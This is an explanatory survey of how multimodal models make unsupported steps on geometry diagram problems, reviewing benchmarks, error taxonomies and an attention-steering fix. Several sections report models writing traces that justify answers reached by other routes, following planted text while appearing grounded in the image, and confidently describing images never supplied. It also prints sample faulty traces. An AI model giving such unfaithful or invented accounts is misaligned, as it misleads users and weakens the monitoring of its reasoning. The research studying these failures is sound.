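# Unsupported reasoning steps in multimodal models on diagram problems

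## Diagram problems, written reasoning and three kinds of unsupported step

A multimodal model, also called a vision-language model, VLM or MLLM, is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a geometry exercise with a figure, it usually writes out a solution before it gives an answer, stating what the figure shows, which theorem applies and what the numbers come to. This written reasoning is the model's trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning model has had extra training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. Some model families include both reasoning and non-reasoning models. For example, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants of the same open model.

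A step in a model's reasoning trace can read well without being justified. A given is a fact the solver may use because the problem text states it or the figure marks it. A step is unsupported if neither the givens nor a valid inference from earlier steps justifies it, even if it is true.

Models make three kinds of unsupported step in particular on diagram problems. A misread label is a number, letter or mark that the model reads incorrectly, or reads correctly but attaches to the wrong part of the figure. An invented given is a condition that the model treats as given although it appears in neither the text nor the figure. Unjustified arithmetic is a calculation that uses an operation or inputs not supported by any theorem or earlier step.

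### How a figure gets into a trace

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small open model converts an image into input for its language model. The system resizes the image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. A small network then merges every two-by-two block of patches into one vector of the kind the language model uses for pieces of words. This vector, called a visual token, represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a figure 560 pixels on each side becomes 400 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL also merges its patches two by two.

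The language model receives the visual tokens and the text tokens in one sequence and produces text, one token at a time. If v is the image, x the question and y₀, y₁, … the output, each new token comes from the distribution

P(yᵢ | v, x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁).

This expression does not distinguish a report of the figure from a plausible continuation of the text. "Angle AOB is 140°" and "angle AOB is 110°" are both possible continuations, and the image makes one more likely without ruling out the other. The model also has a textual prior, an expectation learned from text about what such problems usually say, which can override the figure. Once a wrong number is in the trace, it is among the tokens y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁ on which every later token depends.

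### Why geometry is a hard case

In many questions about photographs, the picture holds all the evidence, but a geometry problem splits its data between text and diagram, and the solver has to combine them. This practice goes back at least to Euclid. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008) points out that in his proof of Proposition I.10, only the diagram identifies the point D as the place where the angle bisector meets the opposite side.

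The amount of information in the figure varies by problem set, but it can be large. *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026) compares eight models on problems about coordinates and curves, with and without the figure. GPT-5.2 scored 73.1% with the figure and 42.0% without it, which was the highest text-only score of any model.

The second difficulty is that a geometric figure need not be to scale, so a solver may rely on some of what it shows but must ignore the rest. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test, sets out the rule in *Mathematical Conventions* (2010). Test takers may assume that lines that look straight are straight, and that points and objects are in the order and relative positions shown. They may rely on lengths and angle sizes only if the figure marks them. One sample figure shows a triangle ABC with a point D on side AC. Test takers may assume that D lies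 between A and C, and that angle ABC is a right angle, because a small square marks it. They may not assume that angles BAD and BDA are equal, even though they look equal. Coordinate graphs and data charts, by contrast, are drawn to scale, so test takers may read values off them by eye.

*HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of models redrawing old printed diagrams, uses the philosopher of mathematics Kenneth Manders's terms for this division. Co-exact properties, such as a point lying on a circle, between two other points or inside a region, still hold when a drawing is slightly inaccurate, so a reader can take them from the figure. No drawing can guarantee exact properties, such as equal lengths, equal angles, parallel lines and tangency, so the text has to state them.

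The distinction between a legitimate reading and an invented given depends partly on convention, though. Tran and colleagues treat the printed textbook figures in their collection as scale drawings and count visibly parallel lines as part of what the reader sees, but they count equal lengths only when the figure marks them. Under another convention, a parallel inferred from appearance alone can be an invented given, so anyone who scores steps has to pick a convention first.

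### A circle problem and three bad solutions

Points A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, and C is on the major arc AB, the longer arc from A to B. In the figure, angle AOB is labelled 140°. What is angle ACB?

The answer is 70°, because an angle at the circumference is half the angle at the centre that stands on the same arc. To prove this when O lies inside triangle ABC, we draw the line from C through O. The radii OA, OB and OC are equal, so triangles OAC and OBC are isosceles, with base angles x and y. The line from C splits angle AOB into two parts, which are exterior angles of those triangles and measure 2x and 2y. So 2x + 2y = 140°, and angle ACB, which is x + y, is 70°. If O lies outside the triangle, the proof uses a difference instead of a sum. If C were on the minor arc, the angle would be 110°.

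Here are three faulty traces for this problem.

- **The misread trace.** "The figure shows ∠AOB = 110°. The inscribed angle is half the central angle, so ∠ACB = 55°."
- **The isosceles trace.** "Since CA = CB and ∠CAB = 55°, the two base angles add up to 110°. Therefore ∠ACB = 180° − 110° = 70°."
- **The 210 trace.** "We have ∠ACB = 210° − 140° = 70°."

The misread trace begins with a perception step, a statement about what the figure shows, which is false here. The next step is a deduction step, which derives something from earlier statements. This deduction is valid, since half of 110 is 55.

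The geometry in the isosceles trace also follows from its premises, but the problem doesn't supply them. C can be anywhere on the major arc, so angle CAB can take any value between 0° and 110°. It equals 55° only when C is at the middle of the arc. Even if the diagram shows C there, CA = CB is still an invented given, because nothing marks the lengths as equal. The trace also never uses the 140°.

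In the 210 trace, the model reads the 140° correctly but subtracts it from 210, which no theorem about circles produces here. The easiest way to get 210 is to add 70 to 140, which requires already knowing that the answer is 70.

Two of these three traces reach the right answer by luck, so a grader who checks only answers would pass them. If the label were changed to 100°, the correct answer would be 50°, but the isosceles argument would still give 70° and subtracting from 210° would give 110°.

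### Right, grounded, faithful

Papers on this subject often run three questions together. Is the answer right? Is each step grounded and valid? Is the trace faithful?

A perception step is grounded if it matches the figure. The term does not apply to deduction steps, which make no claim about the image and can only be valid or invalid. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this distinction. A judge model labels each step of a trace as perception or reasoning and checks only the perception steps against the image.

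However, they call a perception step "visually faithful" if it matches the image, as many papers do. This is confusing because research on text-only models has long called a trace faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The older meaning is the useful one here, and Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) use it in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*.

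A trace can have one property without the other because there is more than one route from the model's internal state to its answer. Uppaal and colleagues show two routes in a small causal diagram, and the same written trace can appear with either. In the first, the internal features lead to the trace, and the trace leads to the answer. In the second, the features lead directly to the answer, through a learned association or a guess from the problem's wording, and the model produces the trace alongside it as a justification.

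| Trace | Answer | Steps | The trace is faithful only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 70°, right | grounded and valid | halving 140 produced the 70 |
| Misread trace | 55°, wrong | reading not grounded; halving valid | the model took the label for 110 and halved it |
| Isosceles trace | 70°, right | invented givens; subtraction valid | the 55° angles produced the 70 |
| 210 trace | 70°, right | reading grounded; arithmetic unjustified | subtracting from 210 produced the 70 |

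The misread trace is the only one with a wrong answer, but it may well be the most faithful of the four, since 55 follows from the stated reading and the stated theorem. The isosceles trace looks more suspicious because its made-up angle is the one that makes the sum come out right, which suggests that the model arrived at 70 first. Rereading the trace can't confirm this or rule it out. Even the correct proof could be unfaithful, if the model had seen the same exercise in training and reproduced its answer.

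A trace can therefore be grounded or faithful without being both. Researchers can test groundedness by comparing the trace with the figure, but to test faithfulness they need an intervention, such as planting a misleading hint in the prompt and looking for its influence in the trace. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues did this and found that the long, fluent traces of reasoning models can appear grounded in the image when they actually follow the planted text.

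### Sorting errors: the SolidGeo scheme

Most published error counts sort whole solutions, not steps, and use their own categories. In a typical example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted 300 wrong answers from each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, into five types. The answers were to problems from *SOLIDGEO*, their benchmark of 3,113 solid geometry problems.

| SolidGeo type | Their definition, in brief | Nearest kind of unsupported step |
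|---|---|---|
| Visual perception error | wrong identification of shapes or numbers in the image | misread label, plus misread shapes |
| Hallucination | factors that appear in neither the image nor the question | invented given |
| Reasoning error | a fault of logic while applying knowledge step by step | unjustified arithmetic, if the faulty step is a calculation |
| Knowledge error | a concept confused or misapplied | unjustified arithmetic, if the wrong concept picks the operation |
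| Calculation error | wrong arithmetic on a correct reasoning path | none: the operation has a reason and only the result is off |

The mapping is close for the first two rows and approximate after that. Unjustified arithmetic has no row of its own, and Wang and colleagues classify one published sample of it as a knowledge error. The problem asks for the number of downward or horizontal paths from the top vertex of an icosahedron to the bottom one, and the answer is 810. In its trace, Gemini assumes five choices at each of five steps, gets 5⁵ = 3125, halves this because only some directions count, and rounds 1562.5 up to 1563. Nothing justifies the five steps or the halving.

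Their sample of a calculation error also contains two other kinds of error. A saw cuts into a round log to a depth CE of 1 inch, and the cut, AB, is 1 foot wide. The problem defines a foot as 10 inches and asks for the diameter CD. In its trace, Gemini takes AB to be 12 inches, writes r² = 1² + 6² = 37 for the radius, and doubles √37 to get 12.12. The 12 contradicts the problem text and seems to come from a textual prior, since a foot is almost always 12 inches. The equation is unjustified because 1² + 6² is the square of the chord AC, not of the radius. The only calculation error is in the last line, since 2√37 is about 12.17.

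The reference answer, 12.16, is also wrong, and it matches the result of the faulty method apart from rounding. The correct diameter is 26 inches, because when two chords cross, the product of the two parts is the same for each chord. Here 5 × 5 = 1 × 25, so the diameter is 1 + 25. A grader using the reference answer would reject a correct solution.

Even with that caution, the proportions are informative. Visual perception errors made up 34% of Gemini's failures and 41% of o1's, while reasoning errors made up 44% and 38%, respectively. Hallucination was rare, at 3% for Gemini and 6% for o1. But the sample contains only wrong answers, which would exclude the isosceles trace and the 210 trace, so the low hallucination figures don't measure how often models invent givens.

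Other schemes classify these errors differently. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) puts misreading and inventing visual evidence into a single class, "visual error". *MMErroR* (2026) has four error types but none for hallucination. It counts missing premises as reasoning errors and puts misunderstood questions in a separate class. The failure cases in *GeoBench* (2025) are close to the three kinds used here, with misread segment labels, hallucinated conditions and conclusions drawn from incomplete evidence. Percentages of "visual errors" are therefore not comparable across papers.

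### MathVerse: one problem, six versions

If the text of a problem repeats what the figure shows, a right answer is weak evidence that the model read the figure. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) started from this concern in *MATHVERSE*. They took 120 problems from existing benchmarks and deleted the sentences that duplicated the diagram. Most models lost a good deal of accuracy, and some scored lower than they had with the full text and no diagram.

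The benchmark they then built contains 2,612 high-school problems: 1,746 in plane geometry, 332 in solid geometry and 534 on functions. Annotators divided the text of each problem, apart from the question itself, into three kinds of information. Descriptive information is plainly visible in the figure, such as which shapes it contains. Implicit properties require a closer look at the figure, such as whether two lines are parallel or two triangles congruent. Essential conditions are the measurements and formulas needed to solve the problem.

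In the circle problem, "A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O" is descriptive, C's position on the major arc is the closest thing to an implicit property, and the 140° is the essential condition.

The annotators then produced six versions of every problem, 15,672 test items in all, by moving this information around.

| Version | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text dominant | descriptive, implicit, essential, question | diagram |
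| Text lite | implicit, essential, question | diagram |
| Text only | descriptive, implicit, essential, question | nothing |
| Vision intensive | essential, question | diagram |
| Vision dominant | implicit, question | diagram with the essential conditions written in |
| Vision only | nothing | diagram with everything written in, including the question |

Going from the vision-intensive version to the vision-dominant version changes two things at once, because it takes the measurements out of the text and puts the implicit properties back in. Comparing text lite with vision dominant is a better test of label reading, since they differ only in whether the text states the essential conditions. A model that reads 140 as 110 can still solve the circle problem in the text-lite version because the text also gives the number, but in the vision-dominant version it can reach the right answer only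 by luck, as in the isosceles trace.

The scores in the original paper are out of date, but they show what the design can detect. GPT-4V, the strongest model Zhang and colleagues tested, answered 54.7% of the text-dominant items correctly and 31.6% of the vision-only ones. College students scored 71.2% and 66.7% on the same two versions, and 41.7% on the text-only version.

The abstract reports the much-repeated result that some models, including Qwen-VL-Max, reach more than 5% higher accuracy without the image. But the gain is in a composite score that gives 70% of the weight to grades for individual steps and 30% to the final answer. Without the diagram, Qwen-VL-Max's composite score rises from 42.8 to 47.9, while its plain accuracy falls from 30.7% to 28.9%. The diagram slightly improved this model's answers, even though its written steps earned lower grades with the diagram present.

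Later experiments often use only part of the set. For example, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues keep only the multiple-choice items, 436 for each version, and drop the text-only version so that every problem includes a diagram.

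## How models misread labels and relations in a figure

When a model solves the text-lite version of a MathVerse problem but fails the vision-dominant one, it has probably misread the figure, though the scores don't show how. Suppose segments BA, BD and BC meet at B, D lies on segment AC, and the angle between BA and BD is labeled 43°. A model can misread the number as 48, or read it correctly but assign it to angle ABC instead of angle ABD. It can also get the label right but miss that A, D and C lie on one line.

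These are a symbol error, an attachment error and a missed relation. The first two are misread labels. In a missed relation, which involves no label, the model fails to recognize that lines meet, or that points are collinear or lie on a circle. The three faults need different fixes. A sharper image may help the model read 43 instead of 48, but it won't show which two sides form the angle.

### Reading characters is the easy part

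Chae, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models*, split the reading of school geometry figures into 36 basic skills and assembled 13,188 questions on them. Most models did well at reading characters, judging absolute position and naming shapes, but badly at angles, parallel lines and tangency. Overall, OpenAI's o3 scored 65% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%, as of May 2025. The researchers got 99% on a sample of 1,080 computer-generated questions. o3's score also fell from 62% on textbook-style figures to 50% on similar figures in other styles.

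Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested attachment and relations more directly in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*. They started with 926 geometry problems that already existed as lists of formal facts, drew new diagrams from the lists, and turned each fact into a question with two options, about seven questions per problem. One of these perception probes asks whether the 50° angle is ABC or ABD. The question gives the number, so it tests very little besides attachment. Another asks which of two triples of points is collinear, which tests a relation.

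Guessing gets 50% on these probes. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025.

| Fact probed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a length | 86.6% | 93.4% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Value of an angle | 68.1% | 87.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Parallel lines | 49.0% | 78.8% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Collinear points | 59.5% | 69.5% | 94.1% | 83.1% |

Lengths are the easiest of the four for every model. A length label normally sits beside the one segment it measures, but an angle label sits between two sides that the model has to identify. Collinearity has no label. GPT-4o scores 69.5% on it, which is what a model would score if it recognized 39% of the collinear triples and guessed the rest.

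Even o3's seemingly modest error rate matters because a problem requires several facts at once. A score of 95% on two-option questions is consistent with reading 90% of the facts correctly and guessing the others. If the errors were independent, a model that reads 90% of facts correctly would read all seven facts of a typical problem correctly only 48% of the time. A model that answers every probe correctly may still fail to solve the problem, since models sometimes read a fact correctly and then don't use it.

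Chung and colleagues also print some of the responses. In one, the figure marks 25° at V, between VY and VW. Qwen2.5-VL-7B finds the label but assigns it to angle ZVY, because the angle "appears" to lie between VY and a tangent. In another, a model relies partly on a textual prior to decide which three points are collinear, favoring an option that "aligns with typical geometric setups", although the question can only be answered from the figure.

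### Changing the letters, adding lines

If models rely on the usual lettering of textbook figures, changing the letters should lower their accuracy. Chung and colleagues redrew each diagram with a different set of letters, for example X, Y and Z for A, B and C, and asked the models to solve the original problem. Accuracy fell slightly for every model tested this way. It dropped from 61.4% to 57.8% for o3 and from 64.4% to 61.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and barely changed for GPT-4o. With 926 problems, the sampling error on a single score near 60% is about ±3 points, so the fall across all the tested models is better evidence than any one drop.

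Extra lines hurt performance more. When the researchers drew one to three random lines between existing points, which left the answer unchanged, o3's score fell to 51.9% and Claude Sonnet 4's to 51.0%. Rotating the figure lowered neither score. Extra lines add sides at a vertex, so each angle label could belong to more angles, and they also create new crossings. The result is better explained by trouble matching labels to parts of the figure and reading relations than by trouble with unfamiliar letters.

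The relabelling test is mild, though, because XYZ is nearly as conventional a name for a triangle as ABC. A harder version would place the letters so that the most familiar angle name referred to the wrong angle.

### MathGlance, later Math Blind

*MATHGLANCE* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that a person can answer at a glance. Its 1,609 questions on 1,198 images cover four tasks: classifying shapes, counting objects, identifying relations, and drawing a box around a named object. About two thirds of the images are plane geometry. On those, as of March 2025, GPT-4o scored 58.4% on shapes, 53.2% on counting, 62.5% on relations and 1.1% on boxes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2%, 51.3%, 52.0% and 18.5% on the same tasks.

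The box scores lower the averages considerably, but they are the least relevant to solving problems, because no geometry solution requires box coordinates. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one closely enough. The 14.0% score for o1 on relations is also doubtful. Those questions offer at most four options, so guessing should get at least 25%, and o1's answers probably didn't fit the format the scoring rules required.

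Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, SVE-Math-DeepSeek, on 200,000 figures paired with text describing their shapes, positions and relations. Its score on plane-geometry perception rose from 35.4% to 84.6%, but its accuracy on MathVerse rose only from 24.3% to 28.1%. Either the model's reasoning was too weak to use its improved perception, or the improvement didn't transfer well to MathVerse's figures.

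In their most relevant experiment, the prompt contradicts the figure, for example by stating that two parallel lines are perpendicular. GPT-4o's accuracy on relations fell from 62.5% to 38.0%, and that of InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, from 60.0% to 18.0%. Irrelevant statements about colours or shapes had much smaller effects on most models. Because the researchers changed only the text, these results are causal evidence that text can override a figure.

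However, a model that accepts the false statement that an angle is right may be following the rules, because a solver should believe a stated right angle over the look of the drawing. The result therefore isn't quite evidence of a misreading. The experiment also doesn't test for a textual prior, because the misleading claim is in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues retitled the work *Math Blind* when they published it at ICLR 2026. The project page's leaderboard adds Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scores 67.0% on plane-geometry relations, but includes no frontier model from 2026.

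### How a 43° mark ends up on the wrong angle

The tests above show where models fail, but not why. In *CVIF*, published in October 2026, Kang, Wei and colleagues propose a mechanism. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen3-VL-32B. In each layer, attention heads assign weights that determine how much information each available token contributes. Kang and colleagues argue that early layers attend to the right part of the figure, but later layers shift attention towards letters and numbers and away from the edges.

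The main example is the 43° mark at B, where three edges meet. The mark belongs to an angle with BD as one side. In late layers, attention concentrates on the letter B and nearby symbols, with too little on the edge BD. The model then defaults to the conventional angle name and outputs that angle ABC is 43°. The second example is a missed relation, where the model is asked which segment crosses BD at E. In shallow layers it attends to C, a point on the correct segment, but in deeper layers attention moves to evidence for AF, a more expected answer.

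#### The entropy measure

To correct the drift, Kang and colleagues need to know at which layers the model is making up its mind. They take the hidden state h⁽ˡ⁾, the vector that layer l produces for the last token of the question, and apply the model's output matrix W to it, as if layer l were the final layer. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary V:

P⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W h⁽ˡ⁾)

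They then compute the normalised entropy of that distribution, where the sum runs over all tokens v in V:

H⁽ˡ⁾ = −(1 / log|V|) Σ P⁽ˡ⁾(v) log P⁽ˡ⁾(v)

The value is 1 if every token is equally likely and 0 if one token has all the probability. In Qwen3-VL-32B, it starts high, changes sharply as a prediction forms, and settles at a low level. Kang and colleagues fit straight lines to the curve, find where it bends, and call the layers there critical. They argue that the model has no interpretation to correct before those layers and that its interpretation is hard to change after them.

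#### The intervention

At the critical layers, the procedure has four steps.

1. A separate object detector, which isn't part of the language model, locates the vertices in the image.
2. The system scores each vertex by how much attention the preceding layers paid to the area around it, and keeps the vertices that score well above average. Around each one it selects visual tokens, which can carry the letter, the edges and any nearby label together.
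3. It raises the attention on those tokens, partly by pulling it back towards its average over the preceding layers. It does this only in heads that already attend strongly to the image but weakly to the selected tokens.
4. It takes the added attention away from the text tokens and rescales the total.

None of this changes the model's weights. The steered model writes a description of the figure, and an ordinary run of Qwen3-VL-32B translates the description into formal statements such as "angle ABD = 43°".

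Kang and colleagues scored these statements on 2,650 figures from each of two collections of annotated plane-geometry diagrams, PGPS9K and PGDP5K. Precision is the share of the model's statements that are correct, recall is the share of true statements that it reports, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. They also counted the figures for which every statement was correct.

| Model | F1, PGPS9K | F1, PGDP5K | Whole figure right, PGPS9K | Whole figure right, PGDP5K |
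|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.85 | 75.23 | 43.47% | 40.11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, steered | 85.58 | 82.84 | 59.47% | 55.77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.89 | 87.07 | 62.04% | 58.26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.33 | 86.86 | 67.77% | 60.68% |

Part of the gain comes from the output format. Writing a description first and then formalising it, without steering, raises F1 on PGPS9K to 79.45. That score may be unreliable, because the published results for this control are identical for one subset of statements and for all statements together, which looks like a copying error. Steering at layers 16, 32 and 48 instead of the critical layers gives 79.86, almost no improvement on the description alone, so the choice of layers seems to matter a great deal.

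### What the steering result proves about the cause

The model reported more facts correctly once its attention changed, even though the image and the weights stayed the same. The visual tokens must therefore have held much of the necessary information, so many of these errors are not failures to encode the image.

Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *NoReGeo*. They wrote 2,500 one-step geometry questions and required immediate answers with no written reasoning. The best proprietary model, from the GPT-4.1 generation of 2025, scored about 65%, while people scored about 74.5%. But a linear probe, a very simple classifier, solved the tasks almost perfectly when trained on the output of a frozen vision encoder, which showed that the encoder's output contained the geometry and the full models weren't using it.

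CVIF's gain does not establish whether drifting attention caused the errors, because CVIF also gives the model vertex positions from an outside detector, which the original model never had. When Kang and colleagues replaced the vertex module with a plain selection of the most relevant visual tokens, F1 on PGPS9K fell from 85.58 to 81.28, so more than half of the total gain of 7.73 points depends on that module. A useful extra control would give the unsteered model the same vertex positions, as text or as dots on the image.

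The entropy curve doesn't identify the cause either. It measures how spread out the prediction is, but not which candidates share the probability or whether the text or the image favours them. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even split between the right angle and the wrong one has a normalised entropy of only 0.06, close to the value of 0 for a prediction with all its probability on one token.

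Kang and colleagues separate structural statements, about which points lie on which lines and circles, from semantic ones, which attach values and marks to parts of the figure. Steering raised F1 on PGPS9K by 10.17 points for structural statements and 5.54 for semantic ones. These gains fit their main example, the 43° attachment error, only loosely, because steering helped more with relations than with attachment.

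A sharper test of the theory would compare figures where the mark sits on the conventionally named angle with figures where it doesn't. If textual priors cause the errors, the unsteered model should fail mostly on the unconventional figures, and steering should help mostly there. This pattern can't be seen in averages over whole collections. The drift towards letters remains a plausible hypothesis, supported but not confirmed by some attention maps and the steering result.

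In tests by Kang and colleagues, five models solved more of the plane-geometry problems from MathVerse's vision-dominant version when they were also given a written description of each figure. Accuracy rose by 1.76 to 5.88 points, with Qwen3-VL-32B going from 53.73% to 58.63%. The baseline had no description, so the results show that a description helps but not whether steering does.

### Which errors GeoThought counted

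*GeoThought* (Shi, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that misjudged spatial relations caused 87.5% of the errors that remained after a model was fine-tuned on worked solutions. The percentage doesn't cover all errors on geometry problems, or multimodal models in general. The best fine-tuned model, a version of the open model InternVL3-8B, correctly answered 73.21% of the 754 test problems in the GeoQA benchmark, which leaves 202 wrong answers.

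Even for that set, the percentage is uncertain. No whole number of errors out of 202 comes to 87.5%, because 176 would be 87.1% and 177 would be 87.6%. The researchers may have rounded loosely or classified a smaller sample, since 87.5% is exactly seven eighths. They give neither the number of errors they classified nor the rules they used, so the result supports no claim more precise than "most of the failures they looked at".

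In their worked example, angle A of triangle ABC is 80°, angle B is 60°, and DE is parallel to BC, with D on AB and E on AC. The problem asks for angle CED. Angle C is 40°, and angles CED and C lie between the parallels on the same side of AC, so they add up to 180° and CED is 140°. The model called CED and C corresponding angles, which are equal, and answered 40°.

When Shi and colleagues asked the model to explain its answer, it correctly defined corresponding angles but placed angle CED above line ED, when the angle lies below it. This looks like a misread relation, since the error involves no label and the definition was correct. But the model gave the explanation after its answer, so the explanation may justify the answer without showing how the model reached it.

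In a small follow-up test, Shi and colleagues corrected the trace by hand, replacing the faulty claim with the statement that the two angles are consecutive interior angles. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B then continued to the right answer, 140°. The model could therefore finish the problem from a correct premise, but the test doesn't show whether it could have found that premise in the figure, because the researchers supplied it.

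### Frontier models in 2026

Many of the scores above belong to models that newer ones have overtaken. The best recent evidence on plane geometry is the comparison by Kang and colleagues, which includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from December 2025. Without steering, each reaches an F1 of about 90 on PGPS9K, well above the 77.85 of Qwen3-VL-32B and the 73.74 of Claude Sonnet 4.5. MathGlance's 2025 scores are badly out of date as a description of current models.

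Whether structure or semantics is harder to read may also have changed. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, scores 60.73 on structure and 70.03 on semantics, so it reads labels and marks better than lines. Gemini 3 Flash scores higher on structure (94.84) than on semantics (85.41), and the gap is wider on PGDP5K (95.31 against 76.63). It makes few errors about which points lie on which line but is weaker at attaching values and marks correctly, although the strict notation may explain some of the shortfall. Errors still accumulate across a figure, so Gemini 3 Flash gets every statement right in only about two thirds of the PGPS9K figures.

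Two studies from outside plane geometry tested later models. *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models* (September 2026) reports a test in which three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1, classified 210 crystal structures from rendered images. Each model got between 53 and 65 wrong. When the researchers supplied the exact three-dimensional geometry as text instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 19.5 percentage points, so errors in reading the image accounted for a substantial part of the failures. However, each model also got 10 to 24 cases wrong from the text that it had got right from the image.

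*GUI-Primitives* (August 2026) tests how well models judge spatial relations on computer screens, such as whether one element contains another or lines up with it. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of 19 models, scored 32% on a subset where people scored 96.9%. Many wrong answers fell outside both candidate regions, which suggests that models have trouble giving a location as well as judging the relation. But when models landed on one of the two candidates, they still chose the right one only about 55% of the time for containment and occlusion, which is statistically no better than chance.

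## Where invented givens come from

An invented given, unlike a misread label, corresponds to nothing stated in the text or marked in the figure. It can come from a textual prior, as when the model adds a right angle because problems of that type usually have one there. It can also come from the figure's appearance, as when the model treats two sides as equal because they look equal. Or the model may fill in a quantity because the calculation can't continue without it.

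A single trace rarely shows which of these causes produced an invented given. The isosceles trace opens with "Since CA = CB and ∠CAB = 55°", which fits all of them. Isosceles triangles are common in circle exercises, C may sit near the middle of the arc in the drawing, and 55° is the value that gives an answer of 70°.

### Priors, appearances and missing quantities

A textual prior probably explains the log problem from SolidGeo, in which Gemini took a foot to be the usual 12 inches although the text defined it as 10. Models also write unsupported steps when they have no figure to mislead them. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small text-only model, a written description of each problem's premises, including those shown in the original diagram. For each of 195 hard problems, GPT-5.4 then checked one trace that had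 reached the right answer, without being told which answers were right. It judged only 12 traces to be supported by the premises, rejected 181 and was uncertain about two. But a rejected trace may contain a bad deduction and no invented given, so the totals don't show how often the model relied on a textual prior.

*SketchJudge* (2026), a benchmark in which models grade hand-drawn diagrams, includes an example of a given invented from the look of the figure. A student is asked to construct the bisector of angle ACB, meeting the hypotenuse AB at D, but instead finds the midpoint of AB and joins it to C, which gives the median. The median runs very close to where the bisector would be, and the model marks the construction correct, although the compass arcs on the page show what the student did. The bisector and the median from C coincide only if CA = CB, so accepting the drawing amounts to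 assuming that the triangle is isosceles, the same invented given as in the circle problem. *SketchJudge* attributes the error to superficial symmetry and "typical diagram layouts", so a prior may have contributed here too.

People make this mistake too. *Ender* (2026), which presents a visual aid for teaching proofs, cites evidence that many students assume a diagram is to scale and draw conclusions from relationships that only look true. Developers know about the problem in models. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) describes a system that stores lessons from a model's visual mistakes, such as not to assume an angle is 90° unless a square symbol marks it.

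Missing quantities are easiest to study in problems that someone has deliberately made incomplete. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) removes conditions from text-only maths problems. In one problem, which no longer gives the numbers of tiles, the model's response assumes a particular size for the square and the border, then returns a numerical ratio. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) has a parallel case with photographs. When asked for the position of a licence plate, the model's trace records that the plate is absent, but because the question requires a location, the model picks the most plausible substitute and gives its position. The hallucinated conditions in *GeoBench* also fit this pattern, since they appeared in a task where models had to identify the premises needed for a sub-goal.

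Researchers could separate the three sources by changing one thing at a time. If a model stops assuming CA = CB when the sides are redrawn with clearly different lengths, the figure's appearance caused the assumption. If the model still assumes this without a figure, the appearance wasn't necessary. If the assumption disappears when the question no longer requires that quantity, the model probably made it to fill a gap in the solution.

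### BMMR: a plotted function that the model ignored

In *BMMR*, a dataset of about 110,000 college-level questions, Xi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was given all the information it needed but replaced it with its own. The figure plots a function f. The problem defines another function, g, and asks for its inflection points, where the curve changes the direction in which it bends. The reference solution finds these points from the graph of f, but the model's trace makes up a piecewise formula for f and derives everything from that.

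If g is the integral of f, as in many exercises of this kind, its inflection points are the turning points of f, and a reader can find them on the graph without a formula. Symbolic differentiation, however, requires a formula. The model could therefore have invented one because its method needed it. A textual prior could also have contributed, since piecewise functions are standard in calculus exercises.

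Xi and colleagues interpret the case as a lack of visual grounding. The trace doesn't show whether the model ignored the curve or tried to read it and failed. They present the case as one illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### MIRAGE: questions with the image removed

A more systematic way to find out what models invent is to ask them about images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions they wrote, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and circuit diagrams. They call a response a mirage if it describes the nonexistent image without any sign of doubt. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted as a mirage any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

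All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. A low-effort version of Gemini 2.5 Pro described a circuit built around a chip labeled LM386, with a speaker and a volume control. This matches a textbook audio amplifier, so the description most likely came from a prior.

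These rates are for models accessed through APIs. In the chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the mirages back.

#### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on them. On average, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

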